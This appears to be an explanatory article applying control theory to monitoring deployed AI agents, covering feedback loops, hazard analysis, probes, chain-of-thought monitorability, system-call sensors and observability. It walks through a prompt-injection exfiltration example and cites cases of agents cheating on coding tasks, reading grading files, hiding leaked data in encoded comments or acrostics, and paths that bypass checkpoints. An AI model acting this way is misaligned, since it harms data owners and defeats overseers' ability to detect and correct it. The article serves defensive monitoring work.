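# Monitoring deployed AI agents with control theory: feedback, observability and limits

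## A deployed agent seen as a feedback loop

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with systems that measure their own behaviour and correct it. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the set temperature, and switches the heating on or off. Aircraft, power stations and chemical plants rely on the same arrangement, but a failed correction there can do much more harm.

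Researchers have recently begun to apply control theory to AI agents. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or an API (an interface through which one program uses another). A company that gives an agent access to its systems has to decide what to measure while the agent runs and how to act on the measurements in time to prevent damage, a problem familiar to control engineers. Much of the work on agents is still in preprint, and some of it offers frameworks rather than experiments.

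### A coding agent and its monitor

A coding agent might work in a company's repository and also have read access to the company's cloud storage. A developer asks it to find out why the nightly billing job fails. The agent reads the source code, runs the tests, opens a few stored invoices, edits a file and runs the tests again. The harness is the software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. The trajectory is the ordered record of the agent's messages, actions and tool results in one session. A monitor is a separate process that reads signals about the agent and scores them or raises alarms.

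Now suppose one of the stored invoices contains an attacker's instructions to copy the customer records to an outside address, and the agent follows them. It lists a folder, compresses some files and uploads an archive. Any of these commands could be part of ordinary work.

Control theory has long had a vocabulary for this situation. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a controlled system, which engineers call a "plant", as one that receives an input, changes under its own dynamics and outside disturbances, and produces an output. A controller compares the output with a target and acts on the difference. These parts carry over to the coding agent as follows.

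| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled system | The room and its heater | The agent together with the repository, the storage and the machines it can reach |
| State | Temperature of air and walls | The text the model is working from, the files as they now stand, the agent's credentials, any processes still running |
| Signal | Thermometer reading | Commands, tool results, storage access records, network traffic |
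| Target | 20°C | "Fix the billing job, and keep customer data inside the company" |
| Disturbance | Cold weather, an open window | The planted invoice, an ambiguous request, a changed software library |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Logging code in the harness and in the storage service |
| Decision rule | Heat if the reading is below the target | Raise an alarm if the monitor's score passes a threshold |
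| Actuator | Heater switch | Block the command, pause the session, revoke a permission, shut the agent down |

State is the least obvious entry. It means everything about the agent and its surroundings that, together with future inputs, determines what can happen next. *Physical AI* puts the relation between state and signal in two lines:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

y(t) = h(x(t)) + ε(t)

Here x is the state, u the controller's input, w the disturbance, y the signal and ε the measurement noise. F describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and h describes which part of the state the sensors pick up. If the agent schedules a script to run at midnight, that script is part of x even after the session ends and the trajectory stops growing. Observability is the question of whether a record of y is enough to work out x.

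A monitored agent involves two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the agent acts, reads the result and acts again, which is why *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes it as a control system that receives only a partial observation of its environment. In the outer loop, the monitor measures what the agent does and intervenes. When the monitor blocks an upload, the harness returns an error message, and the agent reads it and may well try another route. Each intervention therefore changes what the monitor measures next, which makes the monitor part of a feedback loop and not just a filter.

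### Testing before release, monitoring after it

An open-loop controller chooses its inputs without measuring the outcome as it goes, while a closed-loop controller measures the outcome and revises its inputs. According to *Physical AI*, open-loop control works well where the system and its surroundings are repeatable enough, but it cannot correct an error that appears only after the action has started.

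Testing an agent before release and then leaving it alone is open-loop control in this sense. The developer may have run thousands of tests, but after release no measurement feeds back into what the agent is allowed to do. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, argue that the practice came from ordinary automation, where the program follows a fixed path and checking the program amounts to checking its behaviour. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, depends on inputs that no test suite lists, such as the planted invoice, and shifts with whatever the agent has in its context and memory. Testing is still useful, but its results describe only the situations tested, so somebody has to watch the others.

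Keeping logs does not close the loop either. As *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) points out, the usual logging and "observability" products for agents collect data for inspection afterwards and have no influence on the agent during the run. If an engineer reads Friday's log on Monday, the company has a sensor and, in effect, no actuator. (The product category borrows the word "observability" from control theory but uses it loosely, for the collecting of logs and traces.)

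Feedback reduces the effect of disturbances but also feeds measurement noise into the output, and for simple linear systems engineers can calculate this trade-off exactly. Let L be the loop gain, roughly how strongly the loop responds to an error. A stable loop multiplies a disturbance's effect on the output by S = 1/(1+L), and measurement noise by a factor of magnitude T = L/(1+L). S and T always add up to 1. With L = 9, a disturbance shrinks to a tenth of its size, but nine tenths of the sensor's error reaches the output. Nobody has a loop gain for a coding agent, so these formulas can't be applied to one. A similar trade-off is plausible, though, in which a monitor that reacts strongly to a noisy score stops more bad sessions and also more good ones.

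A loop can also hold the wrong quantity steady. A robot arm that controls its position precisely can still crush a fragile object, because nothing measures the force. Similarly, a monitor can track the coding agent's network traffic closely and miss a back door that the agent writes into the repository.

### Where the ideas come from

In 1948, Norbert Wiener set out cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, with feedback as its central mechanism. The Macy conferences of 1946 to 1953 spread the idea to biology and the social sciences (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026, *When control meets large language models*). W. Ross Ashby built feedback into the homeostat, an early adaptive machine. Rudolf Kalman later formally defined observability.

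Two of Ashby's results recur in writing on agents. His law of requisite variety holds that a regulator can keep a system within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances. A monitor whose only actuator is an off switch has too few responses, so it must either kill a session over every doubtful command or let doubtful commands through. The other result, which Ashby published with Roger Conant in 1970, is that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of that system.

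*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) builds on this tradition to define being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It derives the loop by working backwards from the goal. Reaching the goal requires acting on the environment, something must select the actions, and selecting them requires information. The paper therefore identifies three functions, sensing, decision-making and intervention, which run in a cycle. Sensing includes measuring what the last intervention did, and choosing to do nothing counts as a decision.

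The definition is broad enough to cover governments and schoolteachers, so it is of little use for calculation, but it includes things that engineering diagrams tend to leave out. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. For example, someone may have configured a powerful heater never to run at full power. Similarly, many companies could shut down a misbehaving agent, but probably fewer have told the engineer on night duty that she may do so without asking.

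### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers have also used feedback loops to explain accidents. Nancy Leveson set out STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in 2012. STAMP and its associated hazard analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), are based on the premise that accidents result from inadequate enforcement of control. *RL-STPA* (2026) contrasts this with the older view of an accident as a chain of component failures. In Leveson's view, a system can cause harm even when every part works as designed.

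An analyst using STPA names the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the controllers and their feedback channels. Next, the analyst looks for control actions that could be unsafe and traces why each might occur. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that the controllers may be people, teams, programs or language-model agents. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, all of which could occur in the coding example. The pause might never come while the agent uploads the customer records. It might come when nothing is wrong, halfway through a database migration, and leave the database broken. The monitor might revoke the storage permission a minute after the upload has finished. An engineer might lift the pause before anyone has removed the planted invoice.

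Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied this analysis to deployed AI systems. The controller is a human, and the AI is part of the controlled process. The actuators they list are updates to the system prompt or to the software around the model, a new or retrained AI to manage the one that misbehaves, new safeguards at the API, and, in extreme cases, emergency shutdown. Their sensors measure either the larger system or the AI's outward behaviour; they consider methods that probe a model's internals better suited to development. Delays come from limited bandwidth and transmission errors in network connections, and from the teams who may have to prepare a software update.

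Apart from shutdown, these actuators mostly work over hours or days, while an agent can copy a storage folder in seconds. Blocking a command or revoking a permission requires a much faster loop, which the human controller in Barrett and colleagues' analysis could hardly run by hand. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that when the AI acts faster than its controller can respond, the controller has to predict instead of react, and will probably predict badly. Their list is preliminary, and they tried it on a single hypothetical case, an intelligence agency that uses an agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages.

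The closest published analysis to the running example is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026). They studied a coding agent inside a generic frontier AI lab, which they reconstructed from public documents. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Among other things, they flagged a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that issued a command every ten seconds would issue 180 commands in that time.

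Carlucci and colleagues also found gaps higher in the control structure. The documents describe who enforces rules such as the list of permitted commands, but not who writes them, so they don't identify who sets the control loop's target. They give one controller authority to widen an agent's deployment, but don't name anyone with authority to narrow it. These findings concern what developers publish, which may differ from what they do. The researchers also say that other analysts could reasonably draw the control structure differently.

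### Where the analogy is weak

Most theorems in a control textbook take F and h as given. A language model's weights define an exact function from text to probabilities for the next piece of text, but nobody has reduced that function to equations from which an engineer could calculate how a session will unfold. There are no such equations for the repository, the storage or the colleagues who reply to the agent either. Nosrati and colleagues find no unified framework for joining control theory and language models.

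*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) represents the agent's memory, tool outputs, goals and adjustable parameters as separate variables, most of them with a delay. It then derives stability conditions that relate how fast the agent adapts, how often it switches strategies and how long the delays are. However, the functions that drive these variables are placeholders. The linear version also assumes that the memory settles when nothing new comes in, and it is hard to see what would guarantee this for an agent whose context keeps growing. Finally, the agent in the paper controls a physical machine, whereas in monitoring the agent is the system being controlled.

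The target is also hard to express as a number. A thermostat can subtract the reading from the set temperature, but there is no way to subtract an agent's trajectory from an instruction such as "fix the billing job, and keep customer data inside the company". Eslami and Yu include a term for the ambiguity of language, but they set it to zero and leave it to future studies. In practice, a monitor uses a proxy, such as a suspicion score or a list of forbidden actions, so the loop controls the proxy rather than how well the agent follows the instruction.

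The last weakness has no counterpart in a heated room. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI may have its own model of the human controller and may manipulate the information that reaches the sensors, whereas engineers usually assume that measurement noise is unrelated to the controller's goals. An agent could form such a model from reading about monitoring or from having three commands blocked in a row. Manipulation seems the most serious of the three problems, because it undermines the measurements that every other part of the loop depends on.

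### Equations, probabilities and records of events

How much these weaknesses matter depends on which result one wants to use. Stability guarantees need equations. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) gives a typical guarantee for systems in which a language model adjusts the settings of a conventional controller every few seconds or minutes. If the conventional loop tolerates disturbances to its input and the model's error has a known bound, the whole system stays within limits that grow with that bound and with the time between adjustments. The second condition is the obstacle for a coding agent, because nobody can put a number on the largest mistake it might make. The standard matrix test for observability also needs equations. As *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (2026) explains, observability is hard to compute analytically for nonlinear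 systems, so engineers use the system's equations to derive a linear approximation around each state.

Statistical methods for detecting a change in behaviour need only the probability of each signal in normal sessions and in bad ones, not a model of what goes on inside the agent. Suppose that one step in 1,000 uploads something to an unfamiliar address in normal sessions, and one step in 20 does so in compromised sessions. Each such upload is then 50 times as likely under compromise, and a monitor can add up this evidence from step to step. The probabilities have to come from past sessions, and they hold only as long as the agent and its work stay roughly the same.

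Some methods need only a record of events. The runtime monitor in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) appends each new event to the trace and checks every safety property against it. If a property is violated, the monitor pauses the agent, rolls back the action or escalates to a person. While a property remains undecided, it increments a counter. Such a monitor could check the rule "No upload to an outside address after a read from the customer folder" without any theory of language models. It needs a complete log that the agent cannot alter, and someone must have thought of the rule beforehand. It must also detect the upload before the harness carries it out, because pausing the agent afterwards cannot bring the records back.

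## Signals that can be collected from a running agent

A rule such as "no upload after a read from the customer folder" works only if some log records both events. When the compromised coding agent uploads the customer archive, it leaves traces in several places, from the model's internal activations to customer complaints. Different companies hold these traces, and some arrive too late to prevent any harm.

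| Signal | Who normally holds it | When it arrives | How the agent can influence it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations inside the model | Whoever runs the model | Before the action | Only indirectly, since it doesn't choose them the way it chooses words |
| Written reasoning | The model's developer; some developers pass it on only in encrypted form | Before the action | It writes the text, so it can shorten, reword or omit |
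| Messages and tool calls | Whoever runs the harness | Before the action, if the harness waits for the monitor | It chooses the commands and can put the real work inside a script |
| System calls and network traffic | Whoever runs the machine | During the action | It can't avoid them on that machine, but it can move work elsewhere |
| Effects in the outside world | Banks, cloud services, customers | Minutes to weeks later | It can alter any record it has permission to write |

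### Activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. In the simplest kind, an engineer uses labelled examples to fit a list of weights w, and a text of n tokens gets the score

score = (1/n) · Σ w·x(j)

where x(j) is the activation at token j. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

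Probes add little computation because they read activations the model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe using every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 extra arithmetic operations per token. The model itself needs about 54 billion per token, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, so the probe adds less than 0.001%.

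The best-documented use of probes in a product comes from Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to recognise prompts that ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini. They measured accuracy with a weighted error rate that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. On this measure, the best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to classify the same text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain reduced the error further, though the error bars are wide.

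Agents accumulate long contexts, and a probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short malicious passage in a long context. Suppose that 20 tokens of malicious text score 10 each and all other tokens score 0. The average is 2 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but 0.002 in a session of 100,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones. Replacing the average with a maximum, over single tokens or over windows of ten, recovered much of the lost performance.

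However, their results cover only what users type, and they leave what the model writes or does to future work. The results therefore don't cover the billing example, where the user's request is harmless and the attack arrives in a tool result. The probes also did little against attackers who kept rewording their prompts until one got through.

It isn't clear whether activations reveal anything that the text doesn't. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes perform about as well as medium-sized language models reading the same conversations, but leaves open whether some dangerous states show up only in the activations. So far, the argument for probes is that they use less compute. *GateWatch* (2026) notes that a provider may want to run many probes side by side, so each has to be small and fast, and engineers have to be able to work out why it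 fired.

### Written reasoning

Most current agents write out a chain of thought before they act, and this is a monitor's best evidence of an agent's purpose. An agent that lists, compresses and uploads a folder could be making a backup, but if it has just written that it is following an instruction in an invoice to send the records to a new address, there is little doubt about the purpose of the upload. Because the chain of thought comes before the action, the harness can still stop the upload.

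*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for monitoring an agent's written reasoning to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the text must be readable, and it must match the computation that produced the action. The monitor must detect harmful behaviour in the text, and must do better with the reasoning than with the actions alone. The monitor must also be running. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running.

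Models are becoming less dependent on written reasoning. Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, had models answer more than 30,000 questions without writing out any reasoning. They measured a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it, then estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. For the best models, this length has doubled roughly every year for six years, reaching just over three minutes with GPT-5.5. Their median projections are 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with wide uncertainty.

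A later OpenAI model may already have exceeded these projections. OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which suggest that the length of task the model can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Nobody has established that this measurement is comparable to the one behind the projections, but if it is, Astra would be beyond the projection for 2030.

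OpenAI measured monitorability with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, such as whether a planted hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a coding problem. The monitor sees the first model's reasoning, its actions, or both. The score is usually the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72.

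In these tests, monitors that could read the agent's reasoning still did much better than those that saw only its actions, as Guan and colleagues had found. Longer reasoning also revealed more. But Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it writes less, sometimes nothing at all, and leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Its wording also contributed to the lower scores. When Astra cheated on an impossible coding task, it tended to describe the workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more openly about avoiding the constraint.

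When the monitor saw only actions, Astra was easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it was worse at hiding what it did. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used acrostics and image captions. When the monitor saw both reasoning and actions, Astra was generally harder to monitor.

OpenAI also tested whether models can shape their reasoning on request, for example by writing only in lowercase. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly. Astra was following an instruction, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to violate security restrictions, but reasoning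 that mentions only the desk gives a monitor no information about the answer. OpenAI doesn't know why this ability grew, but is fairly confident that it did not come from grading the reasoning directly in training.

Davies and Bearman report similar concerns at developers other than OpenAI. They say that Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible and informative, and that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. They found no developer that discloses indicators for all five conditions. The figures mostly come from the developers' own tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat or compare. This evidence suggests that an incriminating sentence is still very useful to a monitor, but that the absence of one is less informative than it was a year ago.

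Reading the reasoning also takes another model. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using traffic "with significant compute cost", and gives no figure.

### Tool calls and statistics of behaviour

The harness has to handle every tool call anyway, so logging the tool's name, its arguments and the result takes little extra computation. These records are easy to interpret, and the harness can hold a call until a monitor has checked it. An agent can misbehave without any single call looking suspicious, which is a reason to compute statistics over many calls.

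Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, proposes entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. If tool i accounts for a share p(i) of the calls, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

Suppose the coding agent makes eight calls on a normal night: read, read, test, read, edit, test, read, edit. The shares are 1/2 for reading and 1/4 each for testing and editing, which gives

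H = 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 2 + 1/4 · 2 = 1.5 bits

On the night of the attack, the calls are read, read, test, edit, edit, list, compress, upload. Two tools have a share of 1/4 and four have a share of 1/8, so

H = 2 · (1/4 · 2) + 4 · (1/8 · 3) = 2.5 bits

A one-bit jump in entropy is worth investigating in a job that normally looks the same every night. But entropy depends only on the proportions of tool calls, not on which tools were called. A session with four uploads, two compressions and two listings has an entropy of 1.5 bits, the same as the harmless session.

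Arigbabu defines the same quantity over whole sequences of steps, which shows whether an agent takes the same route each time it repeats a task. Information gain is the entropy of the agent's beliefs before it gathers evidence minus the entropy afterwards. It needs explicit probabilities for the competing hypotheses, which many agents don't provide. None of these values is good or bad in itself, so Arigbabu treats them as reasons to inspect the log. High entropy can mean useful exploration or an agent that is lost, and low entropy can mean focus or rigidity.

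The evidence for the method is thin. The larger of two studies used 72 synthetic runs whose structure Arigbabu knew in advance, so it checked whether the formulas respond as intended. The other ran a real study-planning agent on three tasks, once per task in each of two software frameworks. Both frameworks produced an action entropy of 2.322 bits, which is log₂ 5, the value for five different steps taken once each. Arigbabu acknowledges that the values matched because the software translated both frameworks' runs into the same five-step record. Neither study tested whether entropy detects an attack or a malfunction.

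### System calls and network traffic

A program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network address. Each request is a system call. A sensor that monitors system calls can follow the agent and every program it starts, whereas a trajectory records the agent's command but not the system calls that result from it.

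*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a task in which an agent checks a bibliography for invented citations. The agent can load a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts for this kind of work. An attacker adds one line to the skill, telling the agent to refresh a cache by running a script before it reports. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other machines, to an outside server and then checks the citations. The trajectory contains a single tool call that ended without an error, but the system calls show a program opening the key file and connecting to the server. Trajectories also leave out detail in harmless runs. In one, a single entry covered 35 connections to a publication database to look up seven titles.

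AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and reduces the record of each run to the commands the agent ran, the files it touched and the hosts it contacted. Bühler and colleagues tested it on 77 tasks, running each task three times with each of three models. They inspected the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the tests. In 18% of these, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task. In 17%, the agent reached the result without some or all of the guidance in the skill. In 7%, the agent read the files used for grading.

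These percentages show what tests of the final result miss. A trajectory can still reveal some of it, such as an agent opening a grading file. Some of the judgements are also debatable. For example, the researchers counted a web search as unrelated activity when the task was to find out whether citations were real.

Bühler and colleagues wrote fixed rules over single system calls, such as "no reading of private keys", and tested them on five kinds of attack, with one example of each. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs. The rules caught 14 of those 18 and raised no false alarms in the experiment's remaining 32 runs. The four misses were all the same attack, in which a script adds the attacker's server to the project's Git settings as a destination for code. That change stays inside the folder where the agent is supposed to work, and it does harm only if someone later pushes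 code to that server. A sensor can record the change, but someone has to know that it matters. The monitoring did not measurably slow the agent, although with ten runs per condition only a large slowdown would have been detectable.

### Which actions a checkpoint covers

Many companies check an agent's actions at a gateway or in the harness rather than in the kernel. To find out what such checkpoints miss, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can become an action, such as a call to a remote tool server, a direct network connection, or a job handed to the system's scheduler. It pairs each path with each of eight designs, which range from no checkpoint to one in the kernel. For each pair, it determines whether the action passes a checkpoint (checked), takes effect without passing one (bypassed), or fails because something else, such as a network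 filter, blocks it (prevented).

To test all eight designs, a program replayed 15 fixed actions through a real harness, with no language model involved, while a separate kernel sensor recorded what actually happened. An action counted as bypassed if it appeared in the kernel record but the checkpoint had logged no decision on it. A denial reported by the checkpoint counted only if the kernel record contained no trace of the action. Each run began with a forbidden action that the checkpoint had to refuse, because a checkpoint that was still starting up would have looked like one that let actions bypass it.

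| Where the checkpoint sits | Paths it should cover, of 15 | What it can inspect | Actions checked in the test, of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic gateway in front of remote tool servers | 1 | Full content of the request | Remote tool calls only |
| Permission system of the harness | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session | 7 |
| Kernel | 13, and 1 more in some setups | File paths, addresses, history of the process | 7 |

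The kernel checkpoint, a program called ActPlane, checked far fewer actions than a checkpoint in the kernel could. It allowed six actions, denied one and missed eight, because it covers only the system calls that its developers have connected it to. The missed actions were all seven tool calls and one network message. The harness checkpoint covered only those seven tool calls. By these counts, the two together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run that combination.

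Combining checkpoints above the kernel helps less. In their analysis, five paths bypass every such combination, including background processes that outlive the tool call and jobs handed to a scheduler, such as the coding agent's midnight script. Most of the products they classified are at the positions with narrow coverage.

The test actions exercise only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the coverage figures come from reasoning about the designs. "Checked" means only that a checkpoint had the chance to decide, whether or not it decided correctly. The kernel has wide coverage but records little context. Its record shows that some process opened a file of invoices and contacted an address, but not what the process sent or which tool call was behind it, and it includes activity from other programs on the same machine. An engineer has to match this record with the harness log to interpret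 it.

### Effects in the outside world

The kernel records only what happens on its own machine. If the agent asks a payment service for a refund, the kernel's record shows a connection to that service, but the refund itself appears only in the service's books and in the account balance. The company ultimately cares about such external effects, and they can reveal harm that nobody wrote a rule to detect. Collecting them often takes little extra work, since companies already reconcile accounts and answer complaints.

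Signals from the outcomes of an agent's actions often arrive late and are hard to trace to their cause. A customer may take weeks to notice a wrong invoice, and an account balance can change for many reasons. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

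Monitoring also has to cover the places where an agent's actions have effects, which may be outside the company's own systems. Bühler and colleagues cite a case disclosed by OpenAI in which an agent uploaded data to a public text-sharing site only because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. A company that watched only its own accounts and files would have missed the upload. Outside records also help reveal tampering, because an agent that can alter the billing system to make the books balance can't change the bank's copy.

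### Storage, privacy and split logs

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and credit histories would find it impractically expensive to store and process logs of every model call, reasoning step and tool call. Their opinion article gives no storage costs, but a rough calculation shows that the amount of storage needed depends heavily on the signal. A model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer produces about 377 kilobytes of activations per token at two bytes per number. A session of 100,000 tokens therefore produces about 38 gigabytes of activations, compared with less than a megabyte of text. In practice, a provider would compute the probe's score and discard the activations. To apply a better probe to old sessions later, it would have to run the model on them again.

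Sampling reduces the amount of data to log. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where operators may log one packet in 1,000. Sampling is more likely to capture part of a large data theft than a small one. A one-in-1,000 sample would almost certainly include some packets from a stolen 15-megabyte archive, which takes about 10,000 packets, but would almost certainly miss a private key, which fits into a handful.

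The main proposal is to monitor agents according to risk, with detailed logs for an agent that checks loan applications and lighter ones for an agent that summarises meetings. This seems sensible, but it requires knowing beforehand which agents are dangerous, and a billing agent that looks routine could become dangerous if someone plants a malicious invoice. Limiting the computation that monitoring requires may be easier. Anthropic cut the overhead of its real-time classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive check only on what the first one flags.

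Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. The coding agent's tool results include the invoices it opened, so a complete trajectory contains a second copy of some of the data the monitor is meant to protect. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on a common format for agent records, with rules built in from the start on what to log, who may see it and how long to keep it.

A common format would also help with the problem that different companies hold the signals. In the billing example, the model's developer has the activations and the full reasoning, the company has the harness log and the system calls, the cloud provider has the storage access records, and the attacker's server has the archive. Srikumar and Nguyen observe that these parties don't share their data. The company may therefore be unable to find out whether the agent's reasoning mentioned the invoice, and the developer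 may see the reasoning but be unable to tell that the folder held customer records.

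## When the signals reveal the agent's state: observability and estimation

Even if the developer, the company and the cloud provider pooled their records of the coding agent, those records might fit two different situations. The agent might be only repairing the billing job, or it might be doing the same repairs while it waits for a good moment to send off the customer data. A system is observable if no two different starting states give the same record of signals under the same inputs. An engineer can then, in principle, work out the starting state from the record.

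### Kalman's rank test

For linear systems, Kalman reduced the question to a short calculation. Take two variables that describe the theft of the customer records: a, the data copied so far in megabytes, and b, the amount copied per step. Each step adds b to a, and b stays the same:

a(t+1) = a(t) + b(t)

b(t+1) = b(t)

In matrix form this is x(t+1) = A·x(t), where x = (a, b) and A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). A row vector C describes the sensor, so the first reading is C·x and the second is C·A·x. Stacking C on top of C·A gives the observability matrix. With n variables, the stack continues up to C·Aⁿ⁻¹. The system is observable exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of linearly independent rows, equals the number of variables.

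| Sensor | C | C·A | Rank | What two readings give |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total copied, a | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | a and a + b, so both variables |
| Amount per step, b | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | b twice, and never a |

If the storage log shows 300 megabytes and then 340, the agent is copying 40 megabytes per step. But a company that switches on a network meter in the middle of a session and reads 40, 40 and 40 can't work out the total, however long the meter runs. If the meter had run from the beginning, when the total was zero, the company could have added up the readings to get it. Knowing the starting state can therefore make up for a missing sensor.

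The test is pass or fail, and a system that passes can still produce a poor estimate. If each reading of a can be off by 5 megabytes, the estimate of b from two readings can be off by 10 megabytes, a quarter of b's true value.

### Faults in a sequence of events

A monitor often needs to know only whether something has gone wrong, not the agent's whole state. For systems that produce sequences of events, the ability to detect a fault from partial observations in finite time is called diagnosability, a concept that Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, credits to Sampath and colleagues (1995). The fault is an event that the monitor doesn't see, such as the agent starting to follow the planted invoice. The system is diagnosable if there is a fixed number n such that, whatever the agent does after the fault, n further events produce a record that no fault-free run could have produced.

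Suppose every compromised session contacts an unfamiliar address within 20 events, and normal sessions never do. The fault is then diagnosable with n = 20. If the compromised agent can keep reading files and running tests indefinitely, no such n exists, because at every point the record also fits a normal session.

Diagnosability doesn't guarantee a warning in time, because the contact with the unfamiliar address may be the upload itself.

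### Language models as observable systems

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, were to their knowledge the first to study the observability of language models. Kalman's rank test doesn't apply here, and its extension to nonlinear systems needs a smoothness that sequences of tokens lack, so they started from the way a model generates text:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

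u(t) = π(y(t))

y(t) = φ(x(t))

The state x is the context window, which holds the last c tokens. The network φ turns the window into a list of scores y, and π picks the next token u from them. A shifts every token one place and drops the oldest, and B puts the new token in the free place.

The paper's first theorem assumes that φ and π are deterministic. After t steps, the output reveals the last t tokens of the state, and after c steps it reveals the entire state. This is because every token the model writes becomes part of the window. If a four-token window starts with an unknown prompt, two of the prompt's tokens remain after the model has written two tokens, and none remain after it has written four.

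Such a model has no memory apart from the text, so anyone who reads all the text knows the state. But an agent's window may hold several hundred thousand tokens, and the agent's own output may never fill it. Much of the window also consists of tool results, which the equations leave out. The monitor therefore needs a record of everything that enters the window, not only the model's output.

A hidden system prompt makes the model unobservable. The provider places these standing instructions before the user's text, and they stay in the context window. Liu and colleagues tested 100 single-token system prompts on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B and compared the outputs over up to 100 tokens. The largest group of prompts with identical output made up about 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. Within each such group, the model's internal trajectory differed from prompt to prompt, but a reader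 of the output could not have told which prompt was in use.

The user's input affects how much the output reveals. Liu and colleagues tried 1,000 system prompts on GPT-2 and searched for the user prompt that best separates them. With that prompt, the largest group of system prompts giving the same output shrank to 1% of the total, so about ten still could not be told apart. This suggests that a company might learn more by asking an agent well-chosen questions than by only reading its logs.

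They also built a hidden system prompt that makes LLaMA-2-7B insert a link. When the user asked whether large language models are dangerous, the model's first sentence was word for word the one it writes without the prompt, and its second directed the user to an outside website. The text therefore gave no sign of the fault until the link appeared. The prompt was a list of numbers that corresponds to no word, and such prompts took less than ten minutes to find on ordinary graphics cards.

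*Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version. The experiments used small models that always chose the most probable token and had no tools, so we can infer little about current agents from the percentages. But the mechanism is general because it requires only that something the monitor cannot read influences the output.

### Hidden reasoning, memory and sub-agents

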